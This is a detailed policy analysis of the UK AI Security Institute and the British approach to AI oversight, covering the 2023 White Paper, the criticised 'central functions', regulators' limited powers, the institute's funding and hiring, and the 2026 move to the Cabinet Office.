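# The UK AI Security Institute and the Case for Giving Central AI Oversight Legal Powers

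## How Britain oversees AI and where the institute fits

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research unit inside the British government. Its staff test frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose AI models, for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before their developers release them. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It is the best-known part of Britain's system for overseeing AI, which has no single regulator or Act.

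The institute cannot make a company hand over a model. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, it relies on the goodwill of developers (the companies that build and train the models), and only legislation could change that. The institute lacks this power because of a choice ministers made about AI in general, roughly seven months before the institute existed.

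### The 2023 White Paper

A White Paper is a document in which a British government sets out policy, often ahead of legislation and sometimes in place of it. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published one on AI in March 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). Its starting point was that plenty of law already applied to AI. IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* (2024), an overview from a professional body for privacy specialists, lists some of it: data protection law, the Equality Act 2010 (which covers discrimination in hiring, by software or otherwise), consumer law and product liability. Businesses had told the department that this patchwork left them unsure where they stood. The department answered with five principles:

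- **Safety, security and robustness:** an AI system should work reliably, and the people responsible for it should keep checking its risks.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability:** people should be able to learn when an organisation is using AI and, to a suitable degree, how it reaches its results.
- **Fairness:** a system should not discriminate unfairly or undermine anyone's legal rights.
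- **Accountability and governance:** it should be clear who answers for the system.
- **Contestability and redress:** people whom a harmful decision affects should have a way to challenge it.

Existing sector regulators, which have legal powers over one field, were to apply these principles where AI was put to use. The White Paper gives the example of a chatbot, which carries very different risks when asked to summarise a long article than when asked for medical advice. The department therefore saw little sense in regulating the chatbot itself. As a result, one model can fall under several regulators at once. A company selling it as a diagnostic tool may have to satisfy the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), a bank that uses it to advise customers deals with the Financial Conduct Authority, and anyone who gives it personal data deals with the Information Commissioner's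 Office.

The department kept the principles out of statute, arguing that rigid new requirements could hold back innovation and slow the government's own response to a fast-moving technology. It expected to add a legal duty later requiring regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. Regulators would have to weigh the principles seriously but could still judge for themselves what they required in a given case. The duty would come only after a trial period, when Parliament had time, and not at all if monitoring showed that the principles worked without it. In February 2024 the government largely reaffirmed the plan. According to IAPP, it now thought legislation likely at some point, but would act only when "confident that it is the right thing to do".

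There is a good case for this approach when AI is part of a product or service that someone already regulates. The MHRA already knows how to recognise a dangerous diagnostic device, whereas a new AI regulator would have to learn. The approach is much weaker for a general-purpose model that nobody has yet put to use in a setting such as a hospital or a bank. Data protection law covers some of what the model's developer does, and the Competition and Markets Authority published an initial report on such models in September 2023. But no sector regulator was responsible for finding out whether a new model could help someone build a weapon.

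The 2023 White Paper did give central government some work of its own. Ministers had proposed only a small layer of coordination in 2022, and many who responded wanted more. The White Paper added what this report calls central functions, which are tasks that cut across the economy, such as monitoring AI risk and looking for gaps between regulators. Officials carrying out these functions who discover a risk that no regulator covers can write it up, call a meeting or advise a minister, but they cannot require a company to act. A regulator can have stronger powers. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company that breaches the Online Safety Act 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology intended this difference, and wrote that the functions would "neither replace nor duplicate" the regulators' work and would not involve a new AI regulator.

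### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023, a month after the White Paper, the government started the Foundation Model Taskforce to work on the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. It renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce later that year. (Neither is the AI Taskforce that a later Prime Minister created in 2026.)

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the summit that Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. This was the first international summit on AI safety, and its declaration on cooperation over frontier AI drew more than 25 signatories, including China, the United States and the European Union. The new institute's mission was to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". It would do research and technical groundwork to help governments understand and govern the risks, but enforcement was not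 part of its mission.

The AI Security Institute says it is designed like a startup inside government, combining the state's authority with the private sector's expertise and speed. Its senior scientists came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Other governments copied the idea. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan, and several of them had British help.

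On 14 February 2025, Keir Starmer's Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the new name would reflect a "focus on serious AI risks with security implications", according to SC Magazine UK's *AI Safety Institute Takes New Name to Include Security*. The institute would study how people might use AI to carry out cyber-attacks, develop chemical and biological weapons, or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would also work with other parts of government and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, the state's technical authority on cyber security.

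Sources differ on whether this widened or narrowed the institute's remit. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a database of national AI policies, describes a broader mandate that adds offensive and adversarial uses of AI to the original testing of frontier models. The government's word "focus" suggests a narrower one. The two accounts are compatible if the range of the institute's work is considered separately from its emphasis. The institute kept testing models, but ministers began to put deliberate misuse by criminals and hostile states first when they explained its purpose.

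The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation often critical of the AI industry, objected at once. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, pointed to the UK institute's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. Khlaaf saw it as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence and national security, and thought such use dangerous in itself, because the models have inherent cyber vulnerabilities and adversaries can extract sensitive data from them. Khlaaf welcomed the possibility that the UK institute would investigate these risks, but feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would clear the systems for use before they were ready. Khlaaf proposed independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry.

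This was a warning about what might happen, and the statement gave no example of the institute being lenient with a model. The point about independence has held up better than the point about the name, though. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to test has a reason to stay on good terms with that company, and the renaming did not change that. More than a year later, in May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute still had no regulatory power.

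### The institute's place in government since July 2026

Until the summer of 2026 the institute was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the department that had written the White Paper. Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer as Prime Minister that July and broke the department up within days. Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet dated 22 July, moved responsibility for AI strategy, for the use of AI in the public sector and for the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. A press release two days later, Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), gave the institute's new home as the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The two labels overlap, because Burnham had created that office to bring together his own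 staff at Number 10 and the core functions of the Cabinet Office. On either description the institute now sits at the centre of government. (Its website had not caught up by the end of November and still placed it in DSIT.)

Other AI responsibilities went elsewhere. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes AI as the most fragmented part of technology policy after the changes. The business department took AI adoption and preparedness in the wider economy. The culture department took an in-house AI incubator and sole oversight of Ofcom, a role it had shared with DSIT. The fact sheet does not name the White Paper's central functions, so one has to infer that they moved with AI strategy. That matters for a model of regulation that relies on someone at the centre having a view of all the sectors.

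The centre also acquired a second AI body, the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce. It directs and carries out the government's AI strategy, with an emphasis on economic growth and better public services, and ministers modelled it on the taskforce that bought Britain's Covid vaccines. Patrick Vallance, a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser and science minister, chairs it and reports directly to Burnham. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads it politically. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported in August that the official in charge is Ollie Ilott, a director general (one of the most senior civil service grades). The Taskforce has no regulatory role, but it means that the same office is now responsible for testing the most powerful models and for getting the public sector to use AI.

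Narayan is, in practice, the minister who answers for the institute. Neither July announcement names a minister responsible for it, but Narayan holds the AI brief, speaks publicly for the institute's work and attends Cabinet without being a full Cabinet minister. At the time, Ball questioned how much of the scattered AI portfolio any AI minister would oversee from day to day.

The institute has a director, Henry de Zoete, a former government adviser on AI who helped set it up. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported his appointment in August, and Nate Burnikell's as chief strategy officer. By the end of November both men were signing as directors, as they did in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The technology investor Ian Hogarth was still the institute's chair in the middle of the year.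 Jade Leung, previously its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, became vice-chair in the autumn and, at the same time, security adviser to the Taskforce, according to Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

Some of the same people have worked on both sides. Ilott, who now runs the Taskforce, was the institute's founding director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Burnikell was head of safety in the original taskforce of 2023. These ties probably give the institute more influence in government than its formal position would suggest, but this influence depends on who holds which post and doesn't extend beyond government.

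### Three kinds of public body

The institute is an advisory and research unit inside a government department and has no legal existence of its own. Its staff work for ministers, who can rename it, change its priorities, move it or close it without asking Parliament. Ministers have done the first three since 2023. The institute can publish research, advise ministers and sign agreements with willing companies.

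An arm's-length body is more independent of ministers. They set its purpose and usually its budget, but its own management runs it. This gives its day-to-day decisions some protection from politics, but does not by itself give it any authority over the public. For example, the new OneGov Delivery Agency described in the July fact sheet will handle civil service recruitment, pensions and security vetting at arm's length, but it will not be a regulator.

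A statutory regulator gets its powers over people outside government from an Act of Parliament or regulations made under one. Ofcom, for example, can demand information from a company, and the company commits an offence if it refuses without good reason. The law also limits these powers. A regulator can use them only for the purposes in the statute, and a company that thinks the regulator has overstepped can go to court. An agreement between the institute and a developer provides neither these powers nor these limits.

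In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the present with 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so the government created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors. Narayan concluded that a state needs expert institutions as well as laws, and praised the institute as one. The lesson is sound, but the inspectors also had legal powers under the Factory Act of 1833 to enter mills and make rules that bound the owners.

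These categories overlap, which causes much confusion in arguments about reform. "Arm's-length" describes a body's distance from ministers, while "statutory regulator" describes its powers. The MHRA is a regulator with enforcement powers, yet it is legally part of the health department. The Investment Security Unit, which Burnham moved from the Cabinet Office to the business department in the same reorganisation, is an ordinary team of civil servants, but it supports a minister who can block company takeovers under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. Parliament could therefore attach legal powers to the institute's work without moving the institute, by giving them to the minister responsible for it. It could also make the institute independent without giving it any power over developers.

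## Why the central functions were called toothless

The central functions are seven jobs that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave to central government in the 2023 White Paper. (The opening summary lists six, with no separate entry for keeping regulators' interpretations of the principles consistent.) In each job, officials gather information and use it to write a document, hold a meeting or give advice. None of the jobs lets them compel anyone to act, or even to hand over the information. The last column below therefore shows who would have to choose to act before anything changed.

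| Function | What goes in | What comes out | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and evaluation | Data and feedback from regulators, industry and civil society | A judgement on whether the framework works; advice to ministers | Ministers |
| Coherent use of the principles | Regulators' own interpretations of the five principles | Central guidance; a list of conflicts, and of remits or powers that fall short | Regulators, or ministers where a regulator lacks the power |
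| Cross-sector risk assessment | Known and emerging risks, from regulators, industry and academics | A risk register; a view on who is responsible for each risk | The regulator responsible, or ministers and Parliament where there is none |
| Support for innovators | Companies' difficulties in satisfying several regulators at once | Advice and supervised trials of new products | The regulators taking part |
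| Education and awareness | Questions and concerns from businesses and the public | Guidance and publicity | Businesses and consumers |
| Horizon scanning | Trends in AI research and development | Early warnings for the risk register | Officials who run the register |
| International alignment | Foreign rules and technical standards | Advice on where British rules fit with them | Ministers |

Risk assessment matters most here because it is the government's main way of finding a danger that no regulator covers. Officials enter the risk in a register, rank it against others and ask whether it falls within some regulator's remit. If it does, that regulator decides whether to act. If it doesn't, officials work out what might close the gap, such as a wider remit for an existing regulator, and propose it to ministers, who may need Parliament to change the law. The department wanted the register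 to include unlikely catastrophes, such as existential risk from artificial general intelligence. No regulator is responsible for a risk like that at the start, so a warning about it has to go through several steps before anyone has a rule to enforce.

### What the government built

In February 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology responded to the consultation on the White Paper and, on the same day, issued its first guidance to regulators on applying the principles. It had already recruited a risk team with backgrounds in data science, engineering, economics and law. It promised a plan for measuring whether the framework worked, a review of gaps in regulators' powers, and a consultation on the risk register, which it hoped would become "a single source of truth on AI risks". It also planned to have a steering committee by the spring, on which officials and the main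 regulators would coordinate their work on AI.

The government's central work on AI risk has continued. In January 2025 the new Labour government confirmed that a Central AI Risk Function was in place, according to *Governance of AI*, a law firm's summary by Whittaker. The confirmation came in its reply to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, the MPs who scrutinised the department. A year later, a Cabinet Office minister described a register of AI risks in a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026). The register covers national security, defence, the economy and society, and it includes loss of control, meaning situations in which the people responsible for an AI system can no longer monitor, correct or stop it. But even government departments don't have to supply information for it. In the UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*,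 officials only encourage them to keep a log of their AI risks and share it with the central team.

The steering committee is harder to trace. When an MP or peer asked in December 2025 what the department was doing to coordinate regulators, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, did not mention the committee and pointed to three other initiatives. One was the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, in which Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the Financial Conduct Authority and the Competition and Markets Authority work together. The others were a proposed AI Growth Lab for supervised trials and the Regulatory Innovation Office, a unit that encourages regulators to help new products to market. A working committee of officials and regulators would have been the obvious thing to mention, though its absence from a short answer doesn't prove that it never met. The Forum is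 also an odd substitute, since the White Paper had noted that it was not created to deliver all the central functions.

### Who made the charge, and against what

Soon after the White Paper appeared, Tim Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrats' spokesperson on science and technology in the House of Lords, described its plan as "toothless exhortation by sectoral regulators to follow ethical principles" in PoliticsHome's *The long-awaited AI Governance White Paper falls far short*. Clement-Jones criticised the principles and the absence of a lead regulator and of any new enforcement powers. He credited the department with making the case for central coordination, but thought its proposals fell well short of addressing the problems it had identified.

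Verdict, a business technology site, had already reported analysts calling a British "AI rulebook" vague and toothless, but that rulebook had six principles and was apparently the policy paper of July 2022. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin later used the phrase "all eyes, no hands", which describes the central functions better.

Hardly anyone objected to central monitoring, but critics worried that nobody would have to act on what it found. The department received 409 written responses to its consultation, and nearly all of those who answered the question agreed that delivering the functions centrally would help. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, endorsed a central function and asked the government to run it according to good practice in risk management.

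The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, published the most thorough version of the criticism in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023). Its researchers had recommended central functions in 2021, and they welcomed the government's version before listing what it lacked. In a February 2024 statement, the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) praised ministers for building expertise through the risk function and the AI Safety Institute. By October, the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) was arguing that both, along with the regulators they supported, needed a basis in statute.

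"Toothless" is a convenient word for several complaints that would need different laws to fix. Some are much better founded than others.

### No power to direct a regulator

The department wrote that its coordination would support regulators "without undermining their independence", so officials at the centre cannot tell a regulator what to do. When the Financial Conduct Authority investigates a bank, the bank and its customers need to know that a minister hasn't decided the outcome in advance. A general power to direct regulators on anything involving AI would put that assurance at risk, and the risk would grow each year as AI spreads into more of what they regulate.

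In May 2024, the Commons committee sought a compromise in which the steering committee could guide and, where necessary, direct regulators when their remits overlapped, while respecting their independence. This power could settle which regulator takes a case and leave that regulator to decide it. According to Wiggin's *Governance of AI*, the government replied that existing regulators were "best placed" to apply rules in fields they knew, and that the Regulatory Innovation Office would encourage them to work together.

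Regulators do cooperate without orders when they have reason to. In evidence that UK Parliament published in 2026, the AI minister said that the AI Security Institute often speaks to Ofcom, so that Ofcom can use its powers in light of what the institute knows about new models. The power to give orders would matter more where two regulators each thought the other should act. Even then, an order achieves little if the regulator receiving it has no legal power to act, so the inability to compel regulators is, by itself, the least important of the complaints.

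### The duty that never came

A regulator must do what its statute requires, and the five principles are not in any statute. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore expected some regulators to give the principles low priority, or ignore them, where they seemed to conflict with legal duties. Some regulators had told the department they feared that they lacked the statutory basis even to consider the principles.

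The proposed duty to have "due regard" to the principles would have dealt with that fear by giving every regulator clear permission to take the principles into account, and some pressure to do so. British law already uses the same phrase in the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect equality. A court can find that a body failed to consider the question properly, but will not usually substitute its own answer. Similarly, a regulator under the AI duty could have considered a principle and concluded that its sector needed no action.

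The Ada Lovelace Institute thought a regulator could satisfy a duty to consider the principles by stating that it had done so, or by supplying minimal evidence. It wanted regulators to report progress to Parliament against set measures and to publish the data behind their reports. It also wanted a formal process requiring the government to respond when the centre or a regulator identified a risk that existing rules handled badly. This last proposal is probably worth more than the duty itself, because it places the obligation on ministers rather than regulators, and only ministers can introduce a government bill.

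Most people who answered the consultation question supported the duty. Around a third also wanted further targeted legislation, often to expand regulators' powers to investigate. Nearly a quarter said regulators would need more resources to carry out the duty, and others warned that rushing it could disrupt regulation and innovation. In February 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology postponed the decision, saying that a non-statutory approach "currently offers critical adaptability" and that it would first look at regulators' published plans and the review of their powers.

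Adaptability is a good reason to keep detailed technical rules out of an Act, but a weaker reason to avoid this duty. Parliament could have required regulators to have regard to the government's current published principles, which ministers could then have revised without a new Act. The point about resources was stronger, because a small regulator with no AI specialists would have met the duty with paperwork.

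MPs had also foreseen the risk of delay. In *The governance of artificial intelligence*, an interim report published in August 2023, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee backed building on existing regulators. But with an election likely in 2024, it warned that any legislation had to come in the next session of Parliament, as Wired-Gov reported. In December ministers said there would be no AI bill before the election, which they then lost. The legislation that Labour described in January 2025 would instead bind the few companies developing the most powerful models and put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing, according to Wiggin, whose summary doesn't mention a duty on regulators.

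### What regulators published in 2024

While it waited, the department tried asking. Ministers wrote to 14 regulators in early 2024 and requested a public statement from each by 30 April. In the letters, which are in the UK Government's *Request for regulators to publish an update on their strategic approach*, they gave transparency as the purpose. They hoped each regulator would cover four points:

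- the steps it was taking in line with the White Paper
- the AI risks in its field and what it was doing about them
- its current skills and structures, compared with what it needed
- its plans for the next 12 months

Twelve regulators published on the day, according to the trade association techUK. That was a good response to a request with no legal force, and it counts against the idea that regulators would ignore the principles unless Parliament compelled them. For the first time, someone at the centre could read what a large group of regulators saw as their AI problems.

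The exercise had limits. Each regulator assessed its own readiness, and the government had set no common measure for comparing the results. A regulator that published a thin plan, or none, faced no consequence beyond embarrassment. The plans covered the use of existing powers and could not give regulators new ones. Because ministers could write only to existing regulators, the exercise was least informative about parts of the economy that have no regulator.

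### Uses of AI that no regulator covers

Quite a few areas have no regulator that knows the field and is responsible for how AI works in it. The Ada Lovelace Institute named recruitment and employment, which nobody monitors comprehensively even in regulated industries, and private businesses such as retail. It also named education and policing, where an uneven collection of bodies has partial oversight, and central government departments that use AI to administer benefits or detect tax fraud. General laws on data protection and equality still apply in all these areas.

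The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology accepted in the White Paper that some risks might fall outside every regulator's remit. It said that not every new risk needs regulation, and that officials and regulators would propose remedies for important gaps, which Parliament could close with targeted laws. It gave self-driving vehicles as an example. British road safety law works by licensing human drivers, so no regulator could have dealt with a car that drives itself. Parliament addressed that gap with the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, but ministers had wanted a self-driving industry in Britain and manufacturers were asking for legal certainty. There is less pressure to legislate when the people harmed by a gap are scattered and the companies involved are content with things as they are.

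Suppose a chain of shops buys software to draw up its staff rota. The software learns to give fewer hours to people who have turned down late shifts. A mother who can't work after six in the evening loses a third of her income, and her manager can't explain why. In 2023, the law firm AWO examined a similar scenario for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had commissioned it to test the White Paper's proposals.

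The ICO can ask whether the chain used the mother's personal data lawfully and told her enough about it, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) can ask whether the software puts women at a disadvantage. Neither is responsible for general working conditions, so a man without children who lost his hours in the same way might have no regulator to turn to. AWO thought neither regulator was likely to prevent the harm, because they receive little information and have limited powers and resources. The mother could bring a discrimination claim to an employment tribunal and a separate civil claim over her data, but AWO judged these routes impractical for individuals.

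Within the central functions, the risk team can enter rota software in its register, and the officials responsible for consistency can invite the ICO and the EHRC to write joint guidance, which might cover what to tell workers and how to check for bias. The White Paper gives a similar example, in which a fictional recruitment company uses AI to shortlist job applicants and behaves responsibly by following joint guidance. A company that ignores the guidance faces legal consequences only where data protection or equality law already prohibits what it is doing. For other harms, officials can advise ministers to widen a regulator's remit, but the rota stays as it is in the meantime.

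AWO also looked at a bank that uses biometric data to assess mortgage applications, and found better protection. The Financial Conduct Authority concentrates on one sector and has strong enforcement powers, and customers can complain to a free ombudsman. Even so, a customer would struggle to discover that the algorithm had treated them unfairly. A Department for Work and Pensions chatbot that advises benefit claimants came out worst on prevention. AWO thought a regulator was very unlikely to step in, because only the ICO could, and it regulates public bodies lightly.

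In all three scenarios, AWO assumed that Parliament would pass the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which would have loosened the rules on automated decisions. The bill fell at the 2024 election, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 later relaxed those rules too, so the assumption partly held.

### Unequal powers

The mortgage customer and the shop worker had different prospects largely because their regulators differ in strength. To audit an AI system properly, a regulator needs access to its code, data and technical infrastructure. Some regulators can demand this access, but the Ada Lovelace Institute noted that education regulators cannot make organisations in their field publish particular data or provide it to the people who use their services. The ICO and the EHRC cover the whole economy with resources meant for a much narrower remit.

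Even strong regulators have a further weakness, because most of them deal with a technology when somebody sells or uses it. If a fault in a general-purpose model causes trouble in a hundred products, each regulator may be able to deal only with the firms that bought the model, and not with the developer, which is best able to correct the fault. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed that ministers consider a common set of powers for all regulators, including powers to request information from developers and to hold them to safety requirements before a product reaches the public.

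The department never really disputed this. In the White Paper it had listed "insufficient regulatory powers" among the barriers officials should look for, and in February 2024 it announced the review of powers and £10 million to build regulators' skills. The Commons committee welcomed the review and asked the government to publish it. In its January 2025 reply, the government stressed funding and the work of the Regulatory Innovation Office, according to Whittaker's summary, which mentions no promise to publish the review.

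This complaint is the best supported, and it does most to explain the others. If a regulator can't inspect a system that may be unfair, telling it to consider fairness doesn't help much, and neither would an instruction from the centre. The charge doesn't apply equally to all regulators, and it would be wrong to call the Financial Conduct Authority toothless on AI.

### A coordinator that also promotes AI

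The department responsible for monitoring AI risk was also responsible for making Britain an "AI superpower", and its White Paper gave the central functions both aims. Officials were to check whether the framework reduced risks and whether regulators were hindering innovation. When two regulators interpreted a principle differently, officials were to help resolve the discrepancy if it significantly affected innovation. The White Paper set no similar test for discrepancies that left people less safe, although the risk team was to look for risks that nobody covered properly.

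Ministers saw no contradiction, since people who don't trust AI won't use it. This is partly true, but the need for trust only gives a company a reason to deal with harms its customers can see, and a shop's customers don't see the shop worker's rota. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (2023), an academic article published two months after the White Paper, describes leaving AI to sector regulators as promising but criticises central government's growing emphasis on promoting innovation by weakening checks.

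The clearest evidence is what the centre has since asked regulators to do. In 2024 ministers asked for an analysis of the risks in each field. In January 2026 they repeated the exercise on a larger scale, writing to 19 regulators. In their letter, *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, Kendall and Kyle (2026), then the technology and business secretaries, began by calling economic growth "a top priority". Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that ministers wanted each regulator to publish a plan by May with ambitious goals for safe AI adoption, and then to report every year on how its approach had enabled innovation and growth.

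Regulators again did as ministers asked. Breeden and Woods (2026) replied for the Bank of England in April, and Ofcom's plan for 2026–27 describes the request as asking regulators to show how they support the growth agenda. The ICO (2026) replied at the end of May with a plan that included work on consumers' trust in AI. Safety still appeared in the correspondence, but now mainly as a condition of adoption. Ministers' letters evidently have some influence over regulators, and in 2026 ministers used it mostly to promote growth.

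Some people close to government have also wanted the centre to have legal powers. Matt Clifford, the entrepreneur who wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, suggested in 2025 that ministers might have to consider a central body if regulators proved too cautious. Pinsent Masons reported that this body could have statutory powers to license trials of AI products and override sector regulators' rules during those trials. It would have had the authority over regulators that critics found missing in 2023, and would have used it to relax their rules.

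The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had accepted in the White Paper that an independent body might eventually be better placed to run the central functions. The reorganisation of July 2026 instead kept them inside government, probably in the same office as the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce.

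## What money and staff have bought

Ministers postponed the legal duty on regulators, but from 2023 they paid for AI expertise, and most of the money went to the institute. The table below gives the main sums they announced in each financial year (April to March) and the number of technical staff (researchers and engineers, but not the policy and operations teams).

| Financial year | Money announced | Technical staff |
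|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute; £10 million for sector regulators | 1 in June 2023; 23 in early 2024 |
| 2024–25 | £5 million for research grants | Over 30 in May 2024 |
| 2025–26 | £240 million for the institute, to cover the following four years | Over 100 |
| 2026–27 | A further £120 million for the institute | Over 100 in October 2026 |

The team grew very fast at the start. Ian Hogarth recalled in a progress report from the AI Security Institute that the whole science department had one AI researcher when he came to lead the taskforce in June 2023. The taskforce soon tripled its technical team, according to techUK (2024). techUK's *Third progress report towards ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* put the team at 23, with a target of 50 to 60 by the end of 2024. DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 put it at more than 100 (DSIT, 2026),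 and Narayan gave much the same figure in October 2026. These last two figures are too imprecise to show whether the team grew in between.

The Treasury allocated the £240 million in the Spending Review of June 2025, which set departments' budgets for several years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* described it as part of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. Over four years it averages £60 million a year, close to the £66 million a year that the AI Security Institute gave on its website in June 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the extra £120 million in October but did not give a period for it. If the institute spends it over the same four years, its average budget will rise to £90 million a year.

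The institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. It shares these machines with other researchers, so their value shouldn't be counted as part of its budget. One is Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol that the taskforce helped set up and that opened in July 2025. The machines are useful for the institute's own experiments and for testing models that anyone can download. They are less useful for testing a company's private models, because those normally run on the company's own computers and the institute can reach them only with the company's permission.

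Grants are a small part of the total. In March 2025 the UK government opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for outside researchers working on problems such as AI misuse and the protection of critical systems. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* gives a limit of £200,000 per project, so the fund could pay for 25 projects at the maximum grant. The institute also launched the Alignment Project, which Jarvis described to Parliament as a consortium distributing up to £15 million for basic research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Some of that money may come from partners rather than the institute's budget.

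### The regulators' share

The £10 million, if split equally, would come to about £714,000 for each of the 14 regulators that ministers asked for plans in 2024, or about £526,000 for each of the 19 they wrote to in 2026.

DSIT's job advert *Research Scientist* offered £85,000 a year for a post at the institute, plus an employer's pension contribution of £24,624. At that rate, £714,000 would employ six people for a year. It would be enough to train existing staff or build one or two tools, but not to keep a team that could examine AI systems across a whole sector. Regulators have other income, and the larger ones can pay for specialists themselves. The money was a modest start for the smaller ones, which needed the help most.

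The institute's £240 million settlement gives it, in an average year, six times what all the regulators were to share. Ministers therefore spent far more on a body that cannot give orders than on helping the regulators, which can. They did so because one strong team can study a general-purpose model on behalf of everyone, whereas 14 regulators would struggle to hire such a team each. But the arrangement works only if the institute's knowledge reaches the regulators and they have the powers to use it.

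Ofcom is the natural comparison because it regulates large technology companies under the Online Safety Act. DSIT recorded £34 million for Ofcom in its 2025–26 accounts, about half the institute's annual budget, but this doesn't measure Ofcom's spending on online safety, which the Act lets it recover through fees on the larger companies it regulates. The institute has no companies to charge, so ministers decide whether its budget rises or falls. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For a large company, the maximum fine could be many times the institute's budget.

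### Hiring against private salaries

Civil service jobs normally go to the best candidate after a fair and open competition. This protects the public from favouritism, but it is slow. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service appointments, explains in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) that the people the institute wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying.

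The institute took the problem to the Commission in 2024. The law allows the Commission to exempt an appointment from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. The two organisations piloted "Class Approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of people for a defined type of role without an open competition, as long as it put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored the results, then expanded the pilot and raised the number of exceptions the department could make. It has since offered the same approach to other organisations. As a safeguard, it publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts.

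This made hiring faster but did not raise pay. The institute has some freedom over pay, and according to one AISI advert, the role falls outside the standard civil service scale for digital jobs because it needs deep expertise in frontier AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing top technical people into government despite paying less than the private sector.

The work itself is probably part of the attraction. A safety researcher at one company mostly sees that company's models, whereas a researcher at the institute can study unreleased models from several and then brief ministers on them. The AI Security Institute lists its access to models before release among its resources, next to its funding and computing. Its expertise therefore depends partly on that access. If companies stopped sharing new models, the institute would lose one of its best arguments for accepting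 a lower salary, and some staff might leave.

Staff turnover is hard to judge from outside because the published headcounts are totals, which would be the same whether a team kept everyone or replaced a third of its people each year. The leadership has changed, with de Zoete and Leung both new to their posts in the autumn of 2026. As recently as June, the institute had an interim director, Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ. These changes don't show how long researchers stay, but hiring by exception encourages some turnover, since the Civil Service Commission describes exceptions as a way to get specialist skills "for a fixed period".

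Some turnover is useful in a field that changes this quickly, since new arrivals know how companies currently build their models. But researchers who leave take with them knowledge of how earlier tests worked and where they fell short. Their most likely next employers include the companies whose models the institute tests, which could make some staff reluctant to press those companies hard. Higher pay would help the institute keep staff but wouldn't remove this conflict of interest, because the government is unlikely ever to match what the largest AI companies can offer.

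Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff the institute's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. They argue that the institute should not become a research funder or lead the use of AI in public services. It already funds a little research. The risk of it being drawn into public service work may be greater now that it is housed with the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which wants public services to adopt AI and could easily find work for a hundred people who understand the technology.

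### How far expertise can replace powers

In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, UK ministers made the original case for spending on expertise by arguing that governments could make effective policy and regulation only if they understood the technology better. On that view, the institute would not replace law but provide knowledge, and legislation might follow.

Since then, ministers have sometimes responded to calls for legislation by pointing to the institute's work. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions. The reply, in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), described its research and repeated that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. In June 2026 an MP asked for a statutory power to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models. Jarvis answered that the institute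 had tested Mythos and Fable, two models from the American company Anthropic, before their launch, and had then worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on protecting themselves.

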